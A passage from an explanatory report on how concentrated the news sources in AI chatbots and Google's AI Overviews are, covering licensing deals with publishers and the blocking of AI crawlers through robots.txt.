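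The OpenAI row also shows how much the top-ten shortcut can change the result. OpenAI's ten most-cited outlets got 60.9% of its news links, and their squared shares add up to about 794, almost the same as the full HHI. Rescaling those ten shares to total 100% raises the figure to about 2,140. The same links therefore appear moderately spread out without rescaling, with around 12 effective sources, but highly concentrated with it.

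Even without rescaling, 800 is far below the British test's 2,000. The most likely reason is the range of questions. Search Arena's users wrote in about 70 languages from 136 countries, according to *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), and asked about everything from football to software. Pooling an Indian user's question about cricket with a Spanish user's question about La Liga combines outlets that would never appear together in either person's answers. The pooled HHI can then be low even if each user meets only two or three outlets. IPPR's queries were all about British news, and Britain has a limited number of large national newspapers to cite. For a British reader who wants to know how varied their own answers will be, the British test is the better guide, despite its small size.

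Yang also found that models from the same company cited very similar outlets, with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 means the same outlets in the same proportions. Scores between companies were 0.11 to 0.58. In spring 2025, switching to a newer model from the same company would probably have given users few new sources, while switching to another company's product would have given them many.

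Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 English questions on politics, health and the environment, many of them from the same website, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found the same pattern, in which the systems cite a fairly narrow set of sites repeatedly and many others rarely. About 16% of the unique pages cited were AI-generated, according to a detection tool. The rarely cited sites are therefore not all small newspapers, and a lower HHI that comes from AI-generated pages does not benefit the reader.

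### Fewer outlets than Google News

*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models directly with an ordinary news service on the same topics and the same days, which neither the British test nor the Search Arena data did. Every evening for a week in May 2025, the study's software asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the latest online news on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war, sea-level rise and the Polish presidential election. It sent the same topics to Google News. The models were told to return ten articles in English with their web addresses and nothing else. This produced 504 answers from the models and 168 result pages from Google News.

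| System | Links returned | Different sites | Average number of sites per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |

Google News showed roughly twice as many different sites as any of the models. The fairest comparison is with GPT-4o mini, which returned almost the same number of links as Google News. Gemini returned only about five links per request, half the number requested, which alone would limit how many different sites it showed. The researchers checked whether the number of links explained the differences between systems, and their conclusions held.

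Per topic, the difference from Google News was statistically significant for GPT-4o mini and Claude but not for Gemini. Gemini used the most sites per topic of the three models but the fewest overall. This can happen if it uses the same sites across topics, and each of its sites did appear in about three of the 24 topics on average, compared with about two for the other models and 1.6 for Google News. Someone who used Gemini for all their news would keep seeing the same sites, though they would notice little narrowing on any single story.

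The researchers calculated a Gini index for each topic, and only GPT-4o mini was significantly more unequal than Google News. It was also the only model that gave noticeably more space to publishers with OpenAI contracts.

Claude's sites included many that are not news organisations, such as the White House, the American public health agency CDC, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. Counting sites includes all of these as additional sources, although a White House press release is not an independent account of what the White House did. The models also gave The New York Times and the Guardian less prominence than Google News did. The Guardian dominated in ChatGPT and Gemini in the British test a few months later, so one audit's results are a poor guide to another's.

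To check whether wording drove their results, the researchers described the reader to the models in 16 ways, combining rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left-wing or right-wing. None of these changed the findings significantly. They also sent GPT-4o mini the same requests ten times on ten topics. Typically, 80% of the links that appeared in either of two runs appeared in both, so the narrow range of sources is fairly stable from one attempt to the next. It may not hold across products, since people rarely ask a chatbot for a bare list of ten articles, and all three models are now several generations old. The test also left out sport and local news, and used only English.

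### How wording, language and country change the result

ChatGPT links to journalism more often when a prompt asks for "news", according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, a University of Zurich study by Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025). In July 2025 they put 336 prompts to ChatGPT and 840 to Perplexity, using 84 questions in German and French versions and repeating each one. Some prompts asked in general terms for the day's most important news, while others asked about a particular event, such as a parliamentary vote, without using the word "news". Journalism made up 85.2% of ChatGPT's links for the general prompts and 59.5% for the specific ones.

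The researchers did not ask the chatbots to cite anything, because they wanted to see the sources that ordinary users get. Other audits do ask for sources. *The new gatekeepers* (Fink & Fuchs) describes a German study in which typical prompts ended with a request for links.

The language of the prompt strongly affected which sources Perplexity cited. French prompts mostly led to sources from France, and German prompts almost entirely to sources from Germany, though all the users were supposedly in Switzerland. ChatGPT often cited English-language sources instead. For questions in German and French, 23.8% of its links went to British sources and 15.5% to American ones. When the researchers asked how the Swiss army would use extra money, ChatGPT cited Reuters, the Associated Press, the Financial Times, the Independent and a British trade website. When they asked which canton the village of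 Blatten is in, Perplexity cited the World Socialist Web Site more often than the Swiss public broadcaster's German-language site.

When a question was explicitly about Switzerland, Swiss media got 36.7% of ChatGPT's links and 47.1% of Perplexity's. When the question named no country, they got less than 5%. This is perhaps the study's most worrying result for a small country, because a citizen who simply asks for the news is likely to read about their own country's affairs in foreign newspapers, if at all. A measure of concentration would miss this, because the links could be spread evenly over fifty outlets and still include hardly any from Switzerland.

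Among the Swiss outlets that did appear, Vogler and colleagues found fairly high variety, with no type of outlet clearly dominant. ChatGPT gave 14.8% of its Swiss news links to srf.ch, 14.4% to swissinfo.ch and 13.3% to the tabloid site blick.ch. The shares of the top 20 Swiss brands imply an HHI of about 770, or 13 effective sources. But srf.ch, swissinfo.ch and the French-language rts.ch all belong to the public broadcaster SRG. Counted as one source, they have 32.2% of the links, which raises the HHI to about 1,370 and cuts the effective number to about seven. Which figure is right depends on how independent the three newsrooms are in practice. They have separate editors but share an owner and public funding.

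Baidu, the Chinese search engine, is a more extreme example of the same effect. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared the two companies' AI overviews and found that Baidu's most visible sources in Chinese were mainly parts of Baidu's own website. An overview that cites only such pages has an effective number of one by owner, even if several references make it look well sourced.

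### Google's AI Overviews and the smaller websites

AI Overviews have a wider reach than chatbots because they appear to people who never chose to use an AI product. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) compared them with the ordinary results for the same searches. They took 11,372 English queries that people had typed, ran them on Google with the location set to each of 243 countries, and repeated the searches for the seven countries that already had overviews in 2024, which produced 2.8 million results in total.

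For each query, they looked up every linked site in a ranking of the million most popular sites. Ordinary results already favoured big sites, and overviews linked even more often than they did to the thousand most popular sites and less often to sites below that. Both differences were significant. Aral and colleagues warn that less traffic to small sites could leave fewer publishers producing information.

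Most of the queries were not about news. They came from collections of search questions, shopping searches and the question site Quora. The most popular websites include Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit as well as newspapers. The study is therefore good evidence that overviews concentrate links on popular websites, but only indirect evidence about which newspapers they favour.

Aral and colleagues also measured how varied the text itself was. They used software to turn each sentence or bullet point of an overview, and each snippet on the ordinary results page, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how far apart these were on average. Overviews were less varied in every subject category. Since an overview has one writing style and a results page has ten, the researchers had another model paraphrase a quarter of the sample to even out the style, and the gap grew.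 Some of the gap is to be expected, because a text written to answer one question should stick to the point, while ten snippets from ten pages will overlap less closely and wander more.

France had no AI Overviews when Aral and colleagues collected their data in 2025. Google extended them to queries in French on 22 July 2026, according to Smyrnaios's *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (2026). Early measurements suggest that the French press gains little from them. BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026) reports an analysis of 25,000 queries on Google France in which Wikipedia received more citations than all French press titles together. Among press titles, celebrity and women's magazines were cited most. If Wikipedia receives that many of the citations, an HHI for press links alone measures concentration within only a small share of them.

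A separate French study by Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch used a somewhat different method from IPPR's, but Nielsen reports that its results are also about 2,000. The British figures are therefore probably not just a result of the BBC and the Guardian being free to read.

### What to compare the answers with

The audits use different baselines to judge how concentrated AI sources are. The most demanding baseline would be the whole press. Aral and colleagues note that Media Bias/Fact Check, an American site that rates news outlets, monitors more than 9,200 of them. If these were treated as the full list, and every outlet that an AI system did not cite were counted as a zero, the Gini coefficient for Yang's data would rise to 0.99 for OpenAI, 0.97 for Google and 0.96 for Perplexity. Any product would score badly on this test, including a good newspaper's own review of the press, because no answer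 can draw on thousands of outlets. The comparison is mainly useful for checking which outlets or kinds of outlet never appear.

A page of search results is a fairer benchmark, because many people would have used search instead. Minici and colleagues and Aral and colleagues both made this comparison and found that the AI product drew on a narrower set of sites. But search was already concentrated. Yang cites earlier audits of Google's search engine and news service, in which a small number of popular outlets received most of the links.

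The most important comparison for readers is between AI answers and what they would otherwise have read, and older research on search engines and social media is a reason for caution. *Automated Serendipity* (2018), by Fletcher and Nielsen, used survey data from Britain and three other countries and found that people who searched for news used more news sources than people who did not, and were more likely to use both left-leaning and right-leaning ones. Many people had expected search engines and social media to narrow news diets. *More diverse, more politically varied* (2021), by Fletcher, Antonis Kalogeropoulos and Nielsen, found a similar pattern in records of the sites people in Britain visited. Those who used search engines, social media and aggregators for news had more varied diets, though partisan outlets also made up a larger share of them. These studies do not prove that search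 caused the variety, since people who search may simply be more curious, but they do show that people who choose for themselves often return to the same one or two sites.

A market can become more concentrated while each person's sources become more varied. If ten equally popular newspapers each have loyal readers who read no other paper, the HHI for the country is 1,000, and each reader's own HHI is 10,000, the maximum. If all these readers then switch to a chatbot that draws equally on the same five of those newspapers, the country's HHI doubles to 2,000, but each reader's falls to 2,000 because they now have five sources instead of one. The other five newspapers lose their audience, which is bad for them and in time perhaps for everyone.

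How far this holds for real AI answers depends on whether they preserve the differences between their sources and whether people use AI instead of their usual newspapers. So far, most chatbot users seem to be adding AI to the news they already follow.

The tools also link to different publishers, which reduces concentration for the country as a whole. In IPPR's test, the BBC had 41% of the news links in AI Overviews, 31% in Perplexity and none in ChatGPT or Gemini. If British users split their questions evenly between the four, the BBC's overall share would be 18%, about half the average for a leading brand on a single tool. The actual split is uneven because ChatGPT has far more users than Perplexity, and a person who uses only one chatbot gets no benefit from the variety between them.

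## Whether a licence makes a publisher more visible

Contracts are one possible reason each tool favours its own set of publishers. Most researchers and companies that have studied this found that OpenAI's partners get more space in ChatGPT than elsewhere. There is little sign that Google or Perplexity favour theirs. Nobody has yet shown that OpenAI's contracts cause the difference, because the publishers it signs are unusual in other ways that would also make them more visible.

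### Partner outlets in English-language news

Minici and colleagues ran the cleanest test so far as part of their comparison of three AI models with Google News. They listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships, then measured how high each system ranked links to these outlets and what share of its links went to them. Some topics bring up more partner outlets than others on any system, so the statistical model gave each topic its own baseline.

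OpenAI's GPT-4o mini ranked the partners higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its links. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

This comparison controls fairly well for fame, since a widely read newspaper should be prominent in Google News, Claude and Gemini too. It controls less well for differences in what the systems treat as news. GPT-4o mini returned the highest proportion of news sites of the four, while Claude often linked to government agencies and campaign groups. A model that links to more newspapers will link to more partners even if it treats every newspaper alike. GPT-4o mini also picked outlets with better ratings for factual reliability than Google News did. OpenAI says it looks for trusted, high-quality publishers when it chooses partners, so a ranking system that favours reliable outlets would favour partners even if it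 gave them no advantage for signing.

Minici and colleagues report the statistical significance of the two gaps but not their size. GPT-4o mini returned 1,657 links, so even a fairly modest preference could be statistically significant.

### ChatGPT's web version and its API

Minici and colleagues sent their prompts through the API, the interface for software developers, so people who open ChatGPT in a browser may see different answers. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, compared API and browser answers and examined whether licensed publishers are more visible. Over five weeks, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries. The Decoder reports the main figures.

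| | Web version | API |
|---|---|---|
| welt.de and bild.de, share of all references | about 13% | 2% |
| Rank of welt.de among sources | 1 | 61 |
| Rank of bild.de among sources | 5 | 158 |
| Public broadcasters, share of sources | 34.6% | 12.2% |
| Overlap with Germany's most popular news media | 45.5% | 27.3% |

Welt and Bild both belong to Axel Springer, OpenAI's German partner, and their share was more than six times as large on the web version as through the API. But the web version also favoured popular outlets in general, while the API leaned towards Wikipedia and obscure specialist sites. Public broadcasters, which are not on the published lists of OpenAI's partners, had a share 2.8 times as large on the web version as through the API. A general shift towards well-known media could explain some of the Springer gap, but probably not all of it.

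OpenAI does not explain why the two versions differ. The web version may draw on the partners' direct feeds while the API does not. In that case an API test would understate what licensed publishers gain in the product most people use. The English-language result is slightly at odds with this explanation, since Minici and colleagues found that the same API favoured partners, while the German researchers found hardly any Springer links. The difference may come from the prompts, because Minici and colleagues asked only for news articles, which leaves little room for Wikipedia.

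Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for a broad mix of sources. The web version then listed 1.9 times as many sites and the API 1.4 times as many, but the additions included more hyper-partisan sites. One was news-pravda.com, which has reported ties to the Russian government. Some links led to sites that do not exist, such as news-site1.com. A user who suspects that licensed publishers dominate an answer therefore can't safely correct for this by asking for more variety.

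Despite Springer's prominence, the average political position of the cited outlets was between 3.89 and 3.98 on a seven-point scale, close to the German population's average. An average near the middle could come from a good mix of left and right outlets or from a narrow range of centrist ones.

### Welt.de in ChatGPT's answers

*How AI Chooses Its News Sources*, an article by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs, describes a 2026 study in which the German think tank Agora put 675 prompts on politics, business, climate and migration to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT linked to Welt.de more often than to the other nine sites in the top ten combined.

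Only ChatGPT cited Welt.de more than any other source. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity linked most often to Tagesschau, Claude to ZDFheute and Gemini to Deutschlandfunk, all of which are public broadcasters' services. Welt.de's reputation alone can't explain this difference. Poor access to the broadcasters is also an unconvincing explanation, because ChatGPT's web version often cited them in the Hamburg study. Agora suggests that OpenAI's partnership with Axel Springer may be one factor.

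Welt.de received 382 of 4,811 links, or 8%, across all five systems combined, which does not give its share within ChatGPT alone. The typical prompt asked for "today's latest developments", which favours outlets whose newest articles reach the system quickly, as they would through a partner's feed. Welt.de's lead might be smaller for questions less tied to the day's news.

ChatGPT's 777 links went to 120 different sites, while Claude's 900 links went to 209. Perplexity's 930 links went to only 117 sites, and the site linked most often was a public broadcaster. An AI tool can evidently draw on a small set of sites even when no licensing partner dominates.

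### Citations per page

The largest dataset comes from OtterlyAI and PressRanger, who analysed 129.3 million citations of all kinds from seven AI search products in June 2026. On ChatGPT, news pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers with no deal.

The average includes only pages that an AI product cited at least once. Suppose two invented newspapers, the Herald and the Gazette, publish 100 articles each. ChatGPT cites ten Herald articles ten times each and fifty Gazette articles five times each. The Herald averages ten citations per cited page and the Gazette only five, although the Gazette has 250 citations in total and the Herald 100. A high average can therefore mean that a few pages are cited often while the rest of the paper is never cited.

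The 48% also does not show by itself that ChatGPT treats these publishers differently than other products do. The same group is 46% ahead when OtterlyAI and PressRanger pool all seven products, though much of that figure comes from ChatGPT, which accounts for more than half of the group's citations. Publishers that signed only with OpenAI offer a better comparison. Their pages received 112% more citations than unlicensed publishers' pages on ChatGPT and 45% more on the other products. If the 45% reflects these publishers' existing popularity, their pages still received about 1.46 times as many citations on ChatGPT as that popularity would predict (2.12 ÷ 1.45).

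The same test found no licensing effect for the other companies. Google's partners got slightly fewer citations per page in AI Overviews than comparable unlicensed publishers, and Perplexity's partners were level with unlicensed ones on Perplexity. Microsoft's Copilot favoured large licensed publishers no matter which company had signed them. Partners of OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Perplexity all got between 61% and 85% more citations per page on Copilot than unlicensed publishers. OtterlyAI and PressRanger attribute this to the publishers' size. If they are right, size alone can produce a gap bigger than 48%, which is a good reason to rely on the comparison across products rather than the 48% figure.

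A link between contracts and citations helps both firms sell their software, though they say the data show association, not causation. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, adds that the firms have not published how they chose comparable unlicensed publishers.

The dataset has another weakness as evidence about the diversity of political news. Only 5.1% of the citations to licensed publishers went to dated news articles, while 58.8% went to best-of lists, buying guides, money advice and product reviews. The 48% figure mostly concerns questions such as which laptop or insurance policy to buy.

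### Clicks on partners' links

TollBit (2025) found that when ChatGPT showed a link, people were much more likely to click it if it led to one of OpenAI's partners than to another publisher. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, puts the gap in TollBit's data at almost sevenfold. TollBit runs a paywall that charges AI software for access to websites, so it profits when AI companies pay publishers.

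Clickthrough rates from AI tools fell sharply in 2025 for publishers both with and without licensing deals. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, the rate for sites with deals fell from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth. TollBit (2026) reports that the rate for publishers without deals fell from 0.8% in the second quarter to 0.27% in the fourth. By the end of the year, the rate for sites with deals was about five times the rate for those without.

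TollBit suggests that AI companies may place partners' names and logos where readers see them first, and that the partners' rate fell as more publishers shared the best positions. This would resemble the priority placement in OpenAI's leaked 2024 sales presentation. But TollBit is guessing from traffic, and readers may simply click more on names they know.

TollBit's way of measuring clicks may also favour popular publishers. Its rate appears to count visits per fetch, since it equates a rate below 1% with 135 fetches by AI software for each human visitor. In TollBit's own experiments, ChatGPT kept a copy of a fetched page for about 30 minutes and reused it for other users. If 20 people ask about the same breaking story within half an hour and two of them click, ChatGPT has fetched the page once and the rate is 200%. If the 20 questions arrive on different days, ChatGPT fetches the page 20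 times and the same two clicks give a rate of 10%. Large newspapers with stories that many people ask about at once would therefore have higher rates even if users were equally likely to click on every publisher's links.

Another TollBit figure suggests heavier use of partners' work in answers. In the second quarter of 2025, ChatGPT's software fetched partners' pages 88% more often per page than other publishers' pages, up from 10% more in the first quarter.

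Clicks from chatbots barely change what people read. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that chatbots account for less than 1% of the page views publishers get from other sites and services. The clickthrough gap therefore matters mainly as a clue to where ChatGPT puts its links.

### Contracts and accurate credit

AI search tools often credit publishers' work incorrectly, though a publisher might reasonably expect a contract to prevent this. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three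 results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

Partners had no reliable advantage. Time, which has contracts with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle belongs to Hearst, another OpenAI partner, and allows OpenAI's search crawler. Yet ChatGPT correctly identified only one of its ten excerpts and gave no link for that one. The Texas Tribune has a contract with Perplexity, but for three of its ten excerpts Perplexity Pro linked to copies on other websites. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told the researchers that the AI companies intended to show partners' content accurately but had not promised to do so every time.

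The test ran each query once, on tools that are now nearly two years old, and few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt. Its results still complicate every count of links, because when a chatbot credits Yahoo News for a Texas Tribune report, the Tribune has influenced the answer but its citation share is zero.

### Other reasons why partners might do better

OpenAI's partners were mostly famous before they signed. BuzzStream, a company that sells public relations software, analysed about 4 million citations in *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* and found that 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations went to OpenAI partners. Seven of the ten most-cited news sites across ChatGPT and Google's AI products were also OpenAI partners, and BuzzStream concludes that the partnerships explain little. The argument is partly circular because the combined ranking includes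 ChatGPT's own citations, so if ChatGPT favours OpenAI's partners, they will rise in that ranking too.

A publisher's fame is a weaker explanation where researchers compared the same outlets across systems, as Agora and Minici and colleagues did. It is a strong explanation for any figure that compares partners with all other publishers within ChatGPT alone, including the 48% and the sevenfold clickthrough rate.

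Access could matter as much. A publisher that signs a display licence lets the AI company's crawler read its site, while many unsigned competitors block it. If ten newspapers each get 10% of a chatbot's news links, and four of them then block its crawler while nothing else changes, the other six get 16.7% each. Each of the six becomes two thirds more visible, whether or not it has signed a licence.

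The direct feeds that partners supply to OpenAI may help as well, but a feed does not guarantee links. Google's only partner in BuzzStream's count, the Associated Press, supplies real-time information for the Gemini app, but BuzzStream found no links to the Associated Press in Gemini's answers. Perhaps Gemini uses the material without linking to it, or perhaps BuzzStream's questions rarely called for breaking news.

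If fame explains the gap, signing a licence has no effect on visibility. If access or feeds explain it, signing does make a publisher more visible, even though OpenAI's ranking software may treat all available articles alike. Readers who keep seeing Welt.de would hardly notice whether access or a ranking bonus put it there, but the difference matters a lot to competitors. An unsigned newspaper can open its site to crawlers, but it cannot match a ranking bonus that comes only with a contract.

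### The Guardian in ChatGPT and Gemini

In IPPR's British test of October and November 2025, the Guardian was the top news source in both ChatGPT and Gemini. It had signed a deal with OpenAI that February. If it had no comparable deal with Google, its Gemini result shows that a publisher can be the top source without one.

Google announced a deal with the Guardian on 10 December 2025, after the test. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, Google executives Stein and Zaidi (2025) named the newspaper as part of a paid pilot programme for new features in Google News, such as audio briefings and AI-written overviews on publishers' pages there. Their separate list of organisations that supply real-time information to the Gemini app included the Associated Press, Brazil's Estadão, Indonesia's Antara and South Korea's Yonhap, but not the Guardian.

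So there was no publicly known contract for the Guardian's work in Gemini's answers when the paper received more than a third of Gemini's news links. However, Press Gazette reports that the December deals build on existing partnerships, mostly under Google News Showcase. The terms of those partnerships are secret, but Buttle (2025), in *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook*, argues that their real purpose is to secure Google's access to publishers' content for its main products, including AI. If so, an older payment from Google might have had some bearing on Gemini.

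The simplest explanation is that the BBC was missing from both tools and the Guardian is a large newspaper that is free to read. The case shows that a publisher can be prominent without a licence. The OpenAI contract may still have helped the Guardian, because nobody knows what share it would have had in ChatGPT without one. Results from earlier in the year suggest that any boost was not overwhelming. In May 2025, three months after the Guardian signed, GPT-4o mini still gave it less prominence than Google News did. The same was true of The New York Times, which had no OpenAI contract.

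### A test that could separate cause from coincidence

To measure a contract's effect, researchers would need to compare how outlets changed after signing with how similar outlets that did not sign changed over the same period. This difference-in-differences design removes the influence of whatever made the signed outlets popular beforehand, and of changes that affected everyone.

Such changes can be large. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic (Do You See That?)* describes a sharp fall in visits from ChatGPT to other websites after 21 July 2025, which one analyst put down to a shift towards fewer sites that provide direct answers. Some people who manage large sites said they saw no such fall. A newspaper that signed that month might have lost links after signing for reasons unrelated to its contract, as in this invented case:

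| Share of ChatGPT's answers that cite the outlet | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper that signs | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Similar unsigned newspapers, on average | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| Estimated effect of the contract | | | +3 points |

The comparison suggests that the contract helped, although the signed newspaper's results alone would suggest that it did harm. This conclusion assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which researchers can check by measuring both for several months before the signing.

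Measuring visibility by share of links can exaggerate a licence's effect, because the shares must add up to 100% and any gain for a partner is a loss for other outlets. If a partner and its only competitor start at 50% each and the partner rises to 55%, the competitor falls to 45%, and comparing their changes gives an effect of ten points instead of five. Counting the share of answers that cite each outlet largely avoids this, because one answer can cite both.

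Researchers need more comparison groups to separate the possible causes. Newspapers that opened their sites to OpenAI's crawler in the same month without signing a deal would show how much access alone achieves. Tracking the signed newspaper in Claude and Gemini would help reveal the effect of a big scoop, which should raise its visibility everywhere. Researchers should measure from the date OpenAI begins using the partner's feed, which may be months after the press release. Given the German results, they should collect answers from the ChatGPT that ordinary users see as well as from the API.

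The main obstacle to measuring a licence's effect is that few people saved ChatGPT's answers from before the big contracts. The Search Arena conversations that Yang analysed run from March to May 2025, so they include answers from before and after The Washington Post's deal that April. But users asked different questions each week, and a single newspaper would appear in only some of the answers. Researchers could also compare answers from before and after a contract expires. Publishers may soon have better data of their own, since Digiday reports that a new ChatGPT hub for businesses gives them figures on their visibility and clicks. OpenAI could settle part of the question much faster by stating whether its ranking software takes contracts into account.

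## What happens when publishers block AI crawlers

Publishers without a contract can still refuse to let AI companies fetch their pages, and many have done so since 2023. Each publisher decides for itself, but the refusals come mostly from the same kinds of outlet, so they change the mix of sources that an AI answer system can draw on.

### How blocking works

Most websites have a plain-text file, robots.txt, in which the owner lists programs that should stay away from some or all of the site. To keep out Perplexity's crawler, a newspaper adds one line naming PerplexityBot and another disallowing every page. The file can't physically block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to comply. OpenAI says its crawlers follow the file's instructions.

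AI companies run separate programs for separate jobs, and a publisher can accept some and refuse others.

| Company | Collects pages for training | Builds the search index | Fetches a page when a user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

A newspaper that blocks GPTBot but allows OAI-SearchBot keeps its articles out of future training and can still appear in ChatGPT's answers. Blocking OAI-SearchBot removes the newspaper from those answers, though OpenAI says the site can still appear as a navigational link.

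The companies differ most over programs that fetch a page for a particular user. OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the visit. Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt, according to Temso, which keeps a directory of AI crawlers. Anthropic lets publishers block Claude-User, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*. A newspaper that gives all three companies the same instruction can therefore block Claude but remain partly accessible to Perplexity.

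Publishers can also block requests from AI software at their own servers or through a service such as Cloudflare. Blocking by the name a program gives stops only programs that identify themselves honestly. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that both reputable news sites and misinformation sites block such requests, but that the reputable sites' robots.txt files more closely matched what their servers refused.

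Blocking spread quickly after OpenAI published instructions for it in August 2023. By the end of that month, almost 125,000 websites had rules for OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and by November 578,000 did (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*). About 75% of top news publishers have blocked AI crawlers at some point since mid-2023 (Zhao and Berman, 2025, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*). Because GPTBot collects training material, the early counts are weak evidence of how many sites wanted to stay out of AI answers.

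### Why AI Overviews were different

Google uses pages collected by its ordinary search crawler, Googlebot, for both search results and AI Overviews. A publisher that blocked Googlebot to keep its pages out of AI Overviews would also lose its place in search results.

Google offered a robots.txt setting, Google-Extended, that let publishers refuse the use of their pages for training Gemini models and for answers in the Gemini app. The setting controls how Google uses pages it has already fetched and is not a separate crawler, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports that it did not keep a site out of AI Overviews. A "nosnippet" tag did, but it also removed the preview text under the site's ordinary search results. Publishers therefore had no way to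 refuse AI Overviews alone, although it had the largest audience of these products, with more than 2.5 billion monthly users according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

Google now has a separate switch that lets publishers opt out of its AI search features. Britain's competition regulator required it, and Google extended it worldwide on 31 August 2026. Google says in *Search generative AI control* that using the switch does not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in search. Few publishers seem to have tried it. The one switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, and publishers did not know how many clicks they would lose. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's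 AI opt-out*). Google had until 3 December to give British publishers the click figures.

### The BBC in four products

The BBC uses robots.txt to block the crawlers of Perplexity and other AI companies. In IPPR's British test of autumn 2025, it was missing from ChatGPT and Gemini but had the largest share of news links in AI Overviews. This follows from the rules above, since publishers could opt out of ChatGPT and Gemini without harm in search but could not do the same with AI Overviews.

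Tobitt reports that the BBC had blocked Perplexity's crawler and had threatened in June 2025 to sue over the use of its content without permission. The BBC was still Perplexity's most-cited news source. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of getting around blocks with "stealth, undeclared crawlers". Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt but also uses other companies' crawlers, and that it had changed its agreements so that those companies would respect the file too. The links don't show who is right, because they would have looked the same to IPPR's researchers whether they came from a disguised crawler, a supplier or Perplexity-User.

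### Data on 8,082 news and media sites

The BBC is one broadcaster with an unusually large audience. For the press as a whole, the best evidence comes from Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, who followed 8,082 sites through the 48 months from January 2022 to December 2025. They combined three sources:

- Monthly estimates from the analytics company SEMrush of how many visitors each site received from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude, Grok and ordinary search.
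- Archived copies of each site's robots.txt file, which gave the month in which it first blocked each company.
- Ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check for political slant, from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and for factual reporting, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst).

The study counted a site as blocking a platform only if the site refused the programs that index or fetch pages for answers. Refusing GPTBot alone did not count, so the study's figures are more relevant to AI answers than the 2023 counts.

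The traffic figures are commercial estimates of clicks, so they miss any influence a newspaper's reporting has on AI answers that nobody clicks through. They also cover more than the press, since only about a quarter of the sites are newspapers and the rest include foundations, academic journals and broadcasters.

In 2025, clicks from AI platforms were three to eight times as concentrated as clicks from ordinary search:

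| Source of the clicks, 2025 | HHI | Effective number of sites | Factual score (lower is better) | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 57 | 175 | 2.50 | −0.43 |
| Grok (least concentrated AI platform) | 166 | 60 | 2.18 | −0.47 |
| Perplexity (most concentrated) | 475 | 21 | 1.68 | −0.41 |

These HHI figures are far below the roughly 2,000 in the British test because, like the Search Arena data, they pool all subjects and countries.

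All five AI platforms had better factual scores than search. Much of this may be due to the kinds of site they send readers to. Newspapers received 23.6% of the clicks from search but only 6 to 13% of those from AI platforms, while academic journals received 1.7% from search and 10 to 16% from AI. Medical journals are probably more informative about medicine than tabloids, but they don't cover political news. The result may also not apply to AI Overviews, which were not among the five platforms. Zhou and colleagues note that Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sources there than in ordinary search results.

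Four of the five AI platforms sent people to sites whose average political slant was within 0.05 points of that for ordinary search. Claude was further left, at −0.72, which is still a small difference on a 20-point scale. The range of sites was much narrower on the AI platforms, however, and this matters more for viewpoint diversity. Sites rated as centrist received 53 to 66% of AI clicks, compared with 31.2% of search clicks, so a larger share of search clicks went to sites with a clear political leaning.

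### Which outlets block

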